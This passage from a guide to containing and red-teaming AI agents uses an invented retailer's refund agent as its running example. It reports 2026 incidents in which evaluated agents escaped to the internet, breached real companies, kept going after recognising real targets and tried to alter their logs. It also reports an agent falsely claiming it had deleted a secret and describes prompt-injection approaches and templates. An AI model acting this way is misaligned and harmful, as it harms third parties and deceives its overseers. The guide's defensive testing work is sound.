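OpenAI had earlier chances to stop. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network, but staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that the run could continue. The shared service failed on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

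OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, models had reached the internet and gained access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to the company Irregular, was online because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Anthropic noticed the intrusions about three months after the earliest one, and the two organisations it could reach at first had not detected them. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

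Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes another mistake in the same environment. Engineers had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real but little-known web domain. The models had internet access, and a few targeted the real site instead of the simulated one. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot.

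The same evaluation affected other developers because a shared supplier, Irregular, had spread one configuration error across several developers' tests. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes a statement in which Meta said that Irregular's misconfiguration had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. Irregular alerted Google in late July, and Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Irregular says it told all the affected laboratories at that time, so Meta may have learned of its case in the same way. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also lists OpenAI among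 the developers affected through Irregular, although the Hugging Face intrusion began in OpenAI's own environment.

Testers can't rely on an agent to notice when it has left the scope of the test. According to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the model had thought the sites were within scope. Google argued that the model behaved properly because it stopped once it recognised a real company's systems, but by then it had already broken in. In Anthropic's incidents, only the newest of the three models stopped for that reason, and an older one carried on after recognising that its target was real.

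The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access during a hacking exercise so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI had not expected this and had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only the vigilance of people outside the test prevented it.

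Difficult tasks probably made matters worse. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty task description made it look as if the agent could succeed only by going out of bounds. Fault injection can deliberately create the same situation by blocking an agent's usual route to its goal. Before the retailer's testers switch off the order lookup, they should limit what the agent's other tools can do, because the agent may try those instead.

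### Safeguards to set up before the test

The retailer's team starts by creating twenty synthetic customer accounts. It pays for their orders with cards the retailer holds and gives them email addresses on a domain it controls. A successful attack then mostly moves the retailer's money between its own accounts. Testers keep a list of the test order numbers so that they can find and remove the data afterwards. Nothing the model reads should identify the orders as tests, because an agent that receives the word "test" may act differently.

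Invented names and addresses need checking too. Irregular normally checked that fictional company names were not already taken, but still missed a match. It now recommends repeating the check before each run, since somebody may have registered the name since the last one. For addresses that nothing needs to reach, testers can use endings such as .test and .invalid, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them.

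Spending caps limit the loss if the agent goes beyond those accounts. Suppose an experiment on the live fleet goes wrong and every action becomes a £200 refund, the most the agent can pay without approval. At 30 actions a minute, the retailer would lose £6,000 a minute, or £60,000 if staff took ten minutes to stop it. If the experiment ran on only 1 per cent of traffic, the retailer would lose about £600 in the same ten minutes. At full traffic, a total cap of £500 would block the third refund within seconds of the first. The test should have its own payment credential, so that the cap doesn't hold up ordinary refunds, and the payment provider or code in front of it should enforce the limit. Emails and other actions without a price need a limit on how many the agent can take per minute.

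Network limits should also be enforced outside the agent. Anthropic's models were told in writing that they were offline, which contributed to the harm because they treated real systems as part of the simulation. The retailer should use a firewall that blocks every destination except a short list, with settings that neither the agent nor its harness can change. Before each run, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet paths beforehand would have helped reveal its problem sooner.

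That check might still miss a route like the one at OpenAI, which ran through a permitted service. The team therefore has to list every service the agent can reach, and what each of those can reach in turn. For a copy of the refund agent, the obvious risk is the mail server, because it sends messages out. OpenAI is now putting two independent layers of network control around its riskier workloads, so that one weakness should not be enough to let a model out. It also found that models had sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs, although the attempts it saw did not affect the logs its monitors read. The retailer should keep its test record somewhere the agent cannot write.

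The plan then needs an abort condition, a measurable event that ends the test. The retailer might abort after any refund to an unmarked account, £500 in test refunds, or an alert that nobody can explain. One named person, with a deputy, decides whether to abort, and neither should be someone whose work would suffer if the test ended early.

An unexplained alert is the hardest case, because people tend to wait for more information. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is better than waiting for proof of harm, but too slow for the invented fleet, which would take 900 actions in that time. The retailer can pause first and investigate afterwards, since a short delay to a refund does little damage.

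The plan should also state when the test may restart. After OpenAI repaired its shared service and resumed, the agents got out through a different weakness. A repaired environment should go through all the containment checks again, including new attempts to get around the repair.

Responders need enough notice to tell the test from a real attack. Irregular found this difficult in its own evaluations, because permitted hacking sets off the same alarms as a breakout. The retailer can give a few responders the test period, the marked accounts and the abort owner's phone number, and tell them to treat anything outside those limits as real. But notice has a drawback. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the activity continue once they knew it came from an evaluation. Responders therefore need to know what the test is allowed to do as well as when it is running.

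Third parties have to consent to the configuration as well as to the test itself. Anthropic and Irregular were working together willingly but had different ideas about whether the machines were online. Irregular now plans to document the set-up and assumptions of each exercise with its customers. The retailer and its payment provider could sign a page listing which accounts, credentials and network connections are live.

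Nobody can get consent in advance from people whom a test reaches by accident, so the plan should specify who will contact them and how quickly. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and began notifying the organisations three days later, but could not immediately reach one of them. AISI worked with GitHub, the software platform its agents had used, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had dealt with.

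Just before the test, the team checks that the abort works. In the invented case, agents send harmless emails to the marked accounts while the owner triggers the abort, and testers then check the email records for anything sent afterwards. They also submit a small refund to confirm that the payment system rejects it. The team measures how long the stop takes separately. At this stage it only needs to know that every copy of the agent stops, which requires an accurate list of copies. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that all work involving the family of research models behind most of the intrusion had shut down, but six days later it found another version still running.

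Perez argues that agents are characteristically hard to stop, because a stop at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere. Perez's study used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI. It found that when an agentic system could have been stopped but was not, people mostly lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority. Classification by language models leaves some doubt about this result, but rehearsing the abort before a test takes little effort. If the abort fails in rehearsal, the team should postpone the test.

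### Attacks on live systems under EU financial law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed technology risk at banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It requires some of them to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers study who is likely to attack a particular institution and then imitate those attackers. Authorities select these institutions mainly for their importance to the financial system and their exposure to technology risk. The institutions must run a test at least every three years, although an authority can ask for more or fewer. Each test covers several or all of an institution's critical or important functions and is run on the live production systems that support them. If an outside supplier runs some of those systems, the institution must secure the supplier's participation and remains responsible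 for the test.

A European Commission regulation of 2025 sets out the safeguards in more detail. A small control team within the institution manages the test's risks and keeps the test secret from the staff who defend the systems. The authority reviews the scope and the attack plan before the active phase, which lasts at least twelve weeks. Testers may not deliberately interrupt critical functions or bring in systems outside the agreed scope without authorisation. If the test endangers data, assets or services, the head of the control team can suspend it. Testers and defenders later go through the attack together, and the institution draws up a plan to fix what they found.

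The retailer is not a financial institution, so DORA does not bind it. It could still borrow the idea of a control team to supervise a test of its responders. A finance manager, the abort owner and a senior engineer might know about the exercise, while the employees who approve refunds would not.

DORA's threat-led tests are a precedent for supervised attacks on production, but a weak one for chaos experiments there. An engineer who switches off a live approval service as an experiment may interrupt a critical function, which the rules forbid testers to do on purpose. DORA's tests also normally depend on human testers, who can stop when something looks wrong. In the 2026 incidents the attackers were agents, and some kept going after recognising a real target. If the retailer uses a second agent to generate attacks on its support agent, the attacking agent needs network limits, caps and an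 abort condition of its own.

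## Attacking the agent to test its guardrails

Once the isolated copy has passed its containment checks, the invented retailer's team can start attacking it. The team wants to know how often an attacker's text leads to an improper refund, and which guardrail stops the attempts that fail.

### Running the attacks

Testers first email the agent ordinary claims to confirm that each control works in normal use. For example, a £60 claim on a £40 order should fail. They also record how many genuine claims the agent settles correctly.

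Testers then send the attacks by the same route that outsiders' text takes in real use. For the invented agent, that route is the mail server, the input filter and a program that extracts text from attachments, and any of the three can change the result. The extraction program might drop white text, so an attack that works when pasted into the prompt would never reach the model from a PDF. Or the filter might read only the body of the message and let every attachment through. Testers should try each field an outsider can write in, including file names and the customer's name on the order. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that similarly let attackers write only in places a real attacker could plausibly control, such as a review, a code comment or a web advertisement.

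Next, testers bypass the model and send hand-written requests directly to the payment gateway, the program that passes the agent's refund requests to the payment provider (a type of tool gateway). One request might omit the order number, another might use the wrong currency, and a third might attach an employee's approval for a different order. In the invented case, testers find within minutes that the gateway pays a refund on another customer's order, because the harness checks the refund limit earlier and the gateway accepts whatever the harness sends.

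Testers then repeat each email attack several times. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran attacks that had succeeded in the competition, many failed on a second try against the same model. One failed attempt is therefore little evidence that the agent can resist an attack, and testers count any success even if nobody can reproduce it.

The last step is to vary the attack's general approach as well as its wording and format. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attempts into 27 approaches. Imitating the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3 per cent, followed closely by telling the model to stop looking for problems and by promising rewards or threatening penalties. The approaches that worked best against tool-using agents were mostly different from those that worked best against coding agents, so attacks borrowed from a coding test may be a poor test of an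 agent that handles refunds.

Testers can also attack through long conversations. VentureBeat cites a test by the company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time at baseline and 78.5 per cent over several turns.

An attack is also harder to spot when the harmful action resembles the agent's current job, as it always did in the competition. For instance, an agent sorting emails might mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read. The retailer's testers can do the same by asking for an incorrect refund, since the agent handles refunds all day.

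### Judging success by what changed

An agent's reply is poor evidence of what it did. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. One researcher, who did not own the agent, emailed it a secret and pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. A tester who scored that run from the conversation alone would have recorded a successful deletion.

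Refusals can mislead too. Another agent in the study refused a direct request for a social security number that appeared in an email. When the same person asked for the whole email, the agent passed on the number along with bank and medical details.

Shapira and colleagues present eleven cases of failure and describe some attacks that did not work. They wanted to show that such failures exist, and did not estimate how often they happen. Their agents had no restrictions on tool use and could rewrite their own instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how a well-guarded agent would do. The cases are more useful as a source of ideas for tests, and as a warning about how to score those tests.

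The retailer's testers score an attack by copying the payment, order and outgoing-mail records beforehand and comparing the copies with the records afterwards. If the agent writes "your refund is on its way" but the gateway rejected the request, the customer has a false promise but the retailer has lost no money. Testers should record that as a misinformation failure, separate from a wrongful payment.

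The competition scored actions and replies separately. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's tool calls for the harmful action, and a second judge scored whether the final reply gave the attack away. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed both checks, so the published rates are lower than the rates of harm. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5 per cent because only about half of those attempts also produced a reply that met the attacker's criteria. The retailer loses the money whether or not the reply is convincing, so the rate of harmful actions is more relevant to it.

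### Four measures

| Measure | Calculation | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attempts that reach the attacker's goal, divided by all attempts | The definition of an attempt |
| Success within *k* attempts | Share of attack goals that at least one of *k* attempts reaches | Whether the attempts repeat one text or vary it |
| False-positive rate | Legitimate emails or actions that a control blocks, divided by all legitimate ones | Test emails that are tidier than real ones |
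| Task completion under attack | Attacked runs in which the agent finishes the legitimate task and does nothing for the attacker, divided by all attacked runs | Tasks that are too easy |

The reported success rate can depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate is 3.2 per cent of all attempts or 12.8 per cent of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use the first figure, but someone who read only the percentage could not tell which total it was based on.

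Testers should measure an attack's success rate within *k* attempts by running the *k* attempts, because a rate calculated from the single-attempt success rate *p* can be far off. The formula for the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, assumes that the attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Anthropic's model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38 per cent within ten attempts and 99 per cent within a hundred, but the benchmark found 33.6 and 63 per cent. Some targets probably fell quickly while others kept resisting, and applying the formula to an average over both kinds overstates how much repeated attempts help. The formula can also underestimate the success rate if an attacker learns from each failure.

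Measuring task completion under attack shows whether an agent stops work whenever it meets suspicious text, a weakness an outsider could exploit. If hidden text in a supplier's product leaflet made the hypothetical agent abandon every claim on that product, honest customers would go without refunds, even though no money would be missing from the accounts.

### Known attacks and new ones

Much of this method comes from AgentDojo, an open-source test framework that researchers at ETH Zurich built. It simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the chat program Slack and banking. Each test pairs a legitimate user task with an attacker's task hidden in data the agent reads while doing the user's task. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

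In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports experiments with AgentDojo by the unit now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tested agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then wrote new attacks for this model using a random subset of the workspace tasks, and tried them on workspace tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although they were written only for the workspace.

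The result is strong because the held-back tasks show that the team had found a general weakness, rather than just tuning its text to a few cases. Both tests used the same model, and a buyer who saw only the 11 per cent figure would have badly misjudged that model.

CAISI also looked separately at five of the attacker's tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent on a single attempt and 80 per cent within 25 attempts, but the tasks differed widely. Running a malicious script had both a high success rate and serious consequences, while data theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than a harmless email. A single figure that combined wrong refunds with oddly worded replies would be similarly hard for the invented retailer to use.

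AgentDojo's own scores are now a weak guide. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 0 as the best attack success rate on AgentDojo. Since the benchmark uses a fixed set of public attacks, this shows only that at least one defence stops those attacks. The framework is still useful because the retailer can fill it with its own tasks and attacks.

### Two public competitions

Unlike a fixed set, a competition has people who keep looking for something new. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a large one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. They succeeded more than 62,000 times. AI systems judged most entries first, and human experts settled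 appeals.

Every model failed on every type of target at least once. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, against 5.7 per cent for direct attacks in conversation. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, the failures that matter most to the retailer, at 36.8 against 4.2 per cent. A team that only typed attacks into a chat window would have missed most of this weakness. These percentages are the share of user sessions in which an attack succeeded. A session can presumably contain several attempts, which would explain why the overall rate is 12.7 per cent when only about 3.4 per cent of attempts (62,000 of 1.8 million) succeeded.

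The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. On the first query, models broke the rules for 20 to 60 per cent of the target behaviours. Within ten queries, the figure came close to 100 per cent for most models.

The second competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, tested only indirect injection, with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than the first competition's 27.1 per cent, but they are not directly comparable, because the second competition counted individual attempts, required a reply that hid the attack in most scenarios, and used newer models. Its participants had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to target, but a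 disadvantage because they could not adapt to the agent's response over several turns.

Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. In a later re-run of selected attacks, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same one-way pattern. The invented retailer should therefore build its collection from attacks that have beaten strong models. Attacks developed on a cheap open model could easily all fail against the model it rents, without showing whether that model can resist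 stronger ones.

The second competition has become a series. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, the first round took place in the last quarter of 2025 and several more followed between January and August 2026. Gray Swan has also added a three-week public bounty for injection attacks on production agent harnesses. The bounty is closer to what the retailer needs, since the code around the model can stop an attack that works on the model.

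### Results for models released in 2026

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a benchmark developed with Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI. According to the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed, it contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced the benchmark from Gray Swan's first competition because Claude models had nearly reached the maximum score on that one. Little more than a year earlier, most models had failed almost all of the older benchmark within ten queries.

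Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the new results.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

On a single attempt, Opus 5 failed 0.2 per cent of the time and Opus 4.8 failed 0.5 per cent. But VentureBeat reports that Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive automated attacker, succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03 per cent of single attempts, or 2.09 per cent with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The two tests used different scenarios, so adaptation may not account for the whole difference. Even so, a team that had planned for 0.5 per cent would have underestimated the failure rate in the coding test. VentureBeat's headline figure for Anthropic's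 browser agent was higher still, at 31 per cent before safeguards.

Opus 5 did much better in the browser, where attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's *System Card* for its successor, Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), says that the newer model performed similarly or better on every injection test in the card, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and criticised the card for placing this under a reassuring headline.

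Attack success rates differ more between developers than between one developer's successive models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, an article about a Gray Swan tracker, gives rates of 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These are not directly comparable with the rates in the table, but a retailer should consider gaps this large when choosing a model for an agent that pays out money. It should keep its other guardrails even if it chooses the model with the best rate. At 0.2 per cent, a thousand attack emails would still produce two successes on average, and these rates come from simulated tasks that differ from the retailer's own.

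### Putting the limit outside the model

Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks, which attackers revise in response to the defence, have broken published defences with reported attack success rates of zero. They recommend designs that restrict what the agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering its actions.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES as a way to prevent indirect injection deterministically through information-flow control. In systems of this type, ordinary code labels each piece of data with its origin and uses that label to limit what the data may influence. These limits hold however persuasive the text is, because the code enforcing them does not interpret it.

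A refund agent can't ignore untrusted data, since every claim starts with a customer's email. The agent has to rely on the email to identify the order, but the retailer's own systems already record who the customer is, what the order cost and whether an employee has approved the payment. A well-placed limit uses those records and disregards what the model writes about these facts.

### The invented refund agent before and after

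The retailer's team writes 30 versions of the hidden-text attack and sends each one ten times, for a total of 300 emails. Each email contains a genuine complaint about the sender's own order, with hidden text requesting a refund below £200 on someone else's. The team finds six such refunds in the payment records, none approved by an employee, so the attack success rate is 2 per cent.

The refund limit in the harness compares the address on the order with a "customer address" that the model fills in when it requests a refund. The logs show that in eight runs, the model requested the wrong refund but entered the real sender's address, so the limit rejected the request. In the other six, it copied the victim's address from the hidden text, so the addresses matched and the request passed the check.

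The developers move the limit to the payment gateway. The gateway now takes the sender's address from the mail server and the price from the order database, and rejects any request that doesn't match both. The team then repeats the 300 attacks, along with 300 genuine refund claims.

| Invented results | Limit in the harness | Limit in the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Attack emails sent | 300 | 300 |
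| Input filter blocks | 252 | 252 |
| Emails that reach the model | 48 | 48 |
| Model requests the wrong refund | 14 | 15 |
| Refund limit rejects | 8 | 15 |
| Retailer pays the wrong refund | 6 | 0 |
| Agent settles the sender's own claim and pays nothing else | 38 | 43 |
| Genuine claims wrongly blocked, out of 300 | 2 | 11 |

Wrong refunds fell from 6 in 300 trials to 0 in 300, although 300 clean trials cannot rule out a rarer failure. The improvement comes entirely from the gateway. The model was no harder to manipulate, requesting the wrong refund 15 times instead of 14. An attacker can still exploit anything the gateway does not check, such as the wording of the agent's emails.

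The 2 per cent figure also understated the original problem. Five of the six wrong refunds came from one version of the attack, which got past the filter in all ten of its trials and succeeded in five. If that rate held, an attacker who sent this version five times would have had about a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one refund.

The new limit blocks nine more genuine claims than the old one, which raises the false-positive rate from 0.7 to 3.7 per cent. All nine customers had written from an address other than the one on the order, often a work account or a partner's. If half of the fleet's 43,200 daily state-changing actions are refunds, an extra 3 per cent comes to 648 customers a day. At two minutes per claim, staff would need more than 21 hours to check these by hand. The retailer could instead send a confirmation link to the address on the order. Most of the nine would then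 get their refunds without reopening the gap, because honest customers, unlike attackers, can usually open that mailbox.

Anthropic faced the same trade-off when it released Opus 5.5. It temporarily accepted a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on its classifiers' false positives. By November it reported about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, it reduced the blocks by improving the classifier rather than just loosening it.

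The retailer's team also has to attack the revised limit. It still relies on the sender's address, so the next attacks should forge that address. The gateway should accept only senders whose domain the mail server has verified.

### Human, automated and combined red teams

People, programs or both can write the attacks. When both do, people typically look for new weaknesses and a program produces variants of what they find.

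| Red team | Finds best | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | New approaches, misleading stories, gaps between systems | Rare failures that need thousands of trials | Skilled people's time |
| Automated | Weak wordings, rare failures, old faults that have come back | Harms that nobody told it to look for | Model calls, and checking the scores |
| Combined | New approaches, and how often each one works | Whatever neither the people nor their program thought of | Both, plus the work of connecting them |

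*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a similar division of work at Microsoft. The company's red team uses PyRIT, an open-source program, to send and score attacks in bulk, which lets it cover more risks than people could by hand. People make the judgements that need specialist knowledge, familiarity with another culture or a sense of how a distressed user might feel. The team also observes that attackers seldom need sophisticated mathematics, because simple manipulation often works.

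The competitions give a rough idea of what human attacks cost. The first paid about $2.80 in prize money per successful attack, and the second about $4.60. The real cost was higher because the organisers also had to build the scenarios and pay for the model calls, and most participants worked for little or nothing. A company hiring a few specialists would pay far more per attack, but the attacks would target its own system.

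Attackers also varied greatly in skill. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios, and four of those families each consisted entirely of one person's attacks. A small human team may therefore find a great deal or almost nothing depending on who is in it. If it finds nothing, the retailer cannot easily tell whether the guardrails are sound or the team lacked the skill to break them.

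There is less evidence on teams that combine people and AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses three tasks from a hacking contest. On the hardest, one team of people using an AI system solved the whole first part and got much further than any fully automated team, though some of the automated agents lacked the administrator rights they needed to use their tools. A team whose members added nothing to the original task description did no better than the automated ones, so the advantage seems to come from what the people know. The result comes from one team on one task, and that task, breaking into a computer, differs from persuading an agent to pay a refund.

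For the invented retailer, combining the two approaches costs little extra. A security specialist and someone from the refunds department spend a few days looking for false stories the agent accepts. A program then rewrites each promising story in dozens of ways, sends every version to the agent ten times overnight and checks the payment records in the morning. The specialist reads all the reported successes and a sample of the reported failures, because a fault in the scoring program could hide a successful attack or report one that never happened.

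## Injecting faults into tools, models and messages

Every attack described so far required someone to write hostile text. The hypothetical refund agent can also lose money when all its customers are honest, for example if the order lookup returns old data or the model's reply is cut off. Fault injection lets the team see the effects of such failures before customers do.

Error handling needs its own tests because it seldom runs in ordinary use. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018), a paper on testing Java programs, cites bad error handling as the cause of up to 92 per cent of critical failures. In an agent, much of the error handling is left to the model rather than written as code. The harness passes the error message to the model, and the next action depends on the model's reply.

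### A chaos experiment, step by step

Suppose the fictional retailer wants to know what happens when the order lookup times out partway through a claim, returning no answer within the allowed time.

1. The team writes a hypothesis that its records could contradict: "If the first lookup times out, the agent still settles at least 95 per cent of valid claims correctly, and no order gets two refunds."
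2. It measures the steady state by running 300 test claims without a fault. It records the share settled correctly, the refunds per order, and the time and tool calls per claim.
3. It injects one fault. A small program between the harness and the lookup, called an interceptor, replaces the first answer with a timeout.
4. It compares matched runs, which use the same claims, model version, instructions and starting records, with and without the fault.
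5. It restores the system by removing the fault, letting delayed requests finish and resetting the test records. It then repeats some fault-free claims to confirm that the steady state has returned.

The abort condition from the containment plan applies throughout.

The third and fourth steps are easy to get wrong. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent their fault-free runs through the same interceptor, which passed everything on unchanged, so that its presence could not explain any difference between runs with and without faults. They also checked that each fault took effect. In their main experiment, 318 of 16,200 planned faults never did, because the run ended before the point where the fault was due. Counting those runs as survivors would have overstated the agents' robustness.

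A log of each step makes it easier to compare a normal run with a faulty one. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records model calls, tool calls and messages in one trace and marks each injected fault on the operation it disturbed. The normal and faulty runs keep the same structure, so a tester can place them side by side and look for the step where they begin to differ.

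AWS sets its monthly minimum for such experiments so that weaknesses don't accumulate between rounds. It recommends building them into the release process, where a failed experiment blocks deployment, and holding game days every quarter. It warns against testing parts in isolation without making the whole workflow fail. For the retailer, that means following a claim from the customer's email to the payment record, even when the fault is only in the lookup. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* adds that every agent should have its own set of failure tests.

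### Separating the fault from ordinary variation

An agent's runs can vary widely even without injected faults. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which reports 1,920 trials with six models, two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3 per cent of the time. If testers score a faulty run by whether it ends like a fault-free one, even a fault with no effect would score only about 63 per cent. Of the injected faults, only a missing tool clearly lowered the score, to 39.9 per cent.

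Zhou and colleagues use a measure that leaves out tasks the agent could not do anyway:

loss = (faulty runs that fail although the matched fault-free run succeeded) / (all faulty runs whose matched fault-free run succeeded)

This measure still includes some random variation. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, a harmless fault will show a loss of 10 per cent. To correct for this, the retailer can run the fault-free set twice, calculate the loss between the two runs, and count only the excess as the fault's effect.

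The retailer can also compare its 300 claims one by one. Suppose the agent settles 9 claims correctly only in the first of two fault-free sets and 8 only in the second. With the timeout, it settles 24 correctly only without the fault and 7 only with it. If the fault made no difference, those 31 disagreements should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this lopsided only about once in 300 experiments. The best estimate is that the timeout reduces the number of correctly settled claims by 17 in 300, or 5.7 per cent of all claims.

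These calculations assume 300 different claims, because repeated runs of one task resemble each other. Zhou and colleagues ran everything three times, so they estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole tasks.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, removed variation between runs. Their software produces the same output whenever it receives the same input, and all 666 conversations they reran for their second study came out identical. Any difference in how an agent responded to two versions of an error message therefore came from the change in the message. However, they saw only one path per input, while a live agent usually varies its wording and may take several paths.

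The average effect of a fault can also be misleading. When Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one model reply by a second in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together, the whole job took 48 seconds longer on average. The median increase was about 14 seconds, so a few very slow runs pulled up the mean. They ran each of 30 tasks five times per condition, and some of the extra time may be ordinary variation in how long the agents exchange messages. In a simple two-agent demonstration, the same delay added 1.05 seconds.

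### Where faults enter

| Entry point | Typical faults | Example in the invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | Timeout, rate limit (a refusal because too many requests arrived), truncated or empty reply | The reply breaks off before the refund amount |
| Tools | Error message, delay, missing tool, renamed field, plausible but wrong data | The lookup returns the price of a different order |
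| Memory | Missing, outdated or oversized entries | A saved note still describes last year's refund policy |
| Messages between agents | Lost, late, repeated, incomplete or misdirected messages | An agent that reads claims passes on the order number but omits an earlier refund |

The last row would apply only if the retailer split the work between several agents.

The fault a tester injects can differ from what the agent receives. When Zhou and colleagues disrupted their agents' network, 36 per cent of the faulty runs showed none of the symptoms they tracked. A fixed network delay reached the agents as a late message in 58.3 per cent of runs and as a timeout in the rest. It is usually more efficient to inject the symptom directly, as the retailer's interceptor does, and to save network faults for checking that the connections recover.

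Researchers have done the least work on injecting faults into memory. The closest published test overflows the context window with a large tool response. It doesn't cover a memory entry that was correct when the agent saved it but has since gone out of date.

### Which faults do most damage

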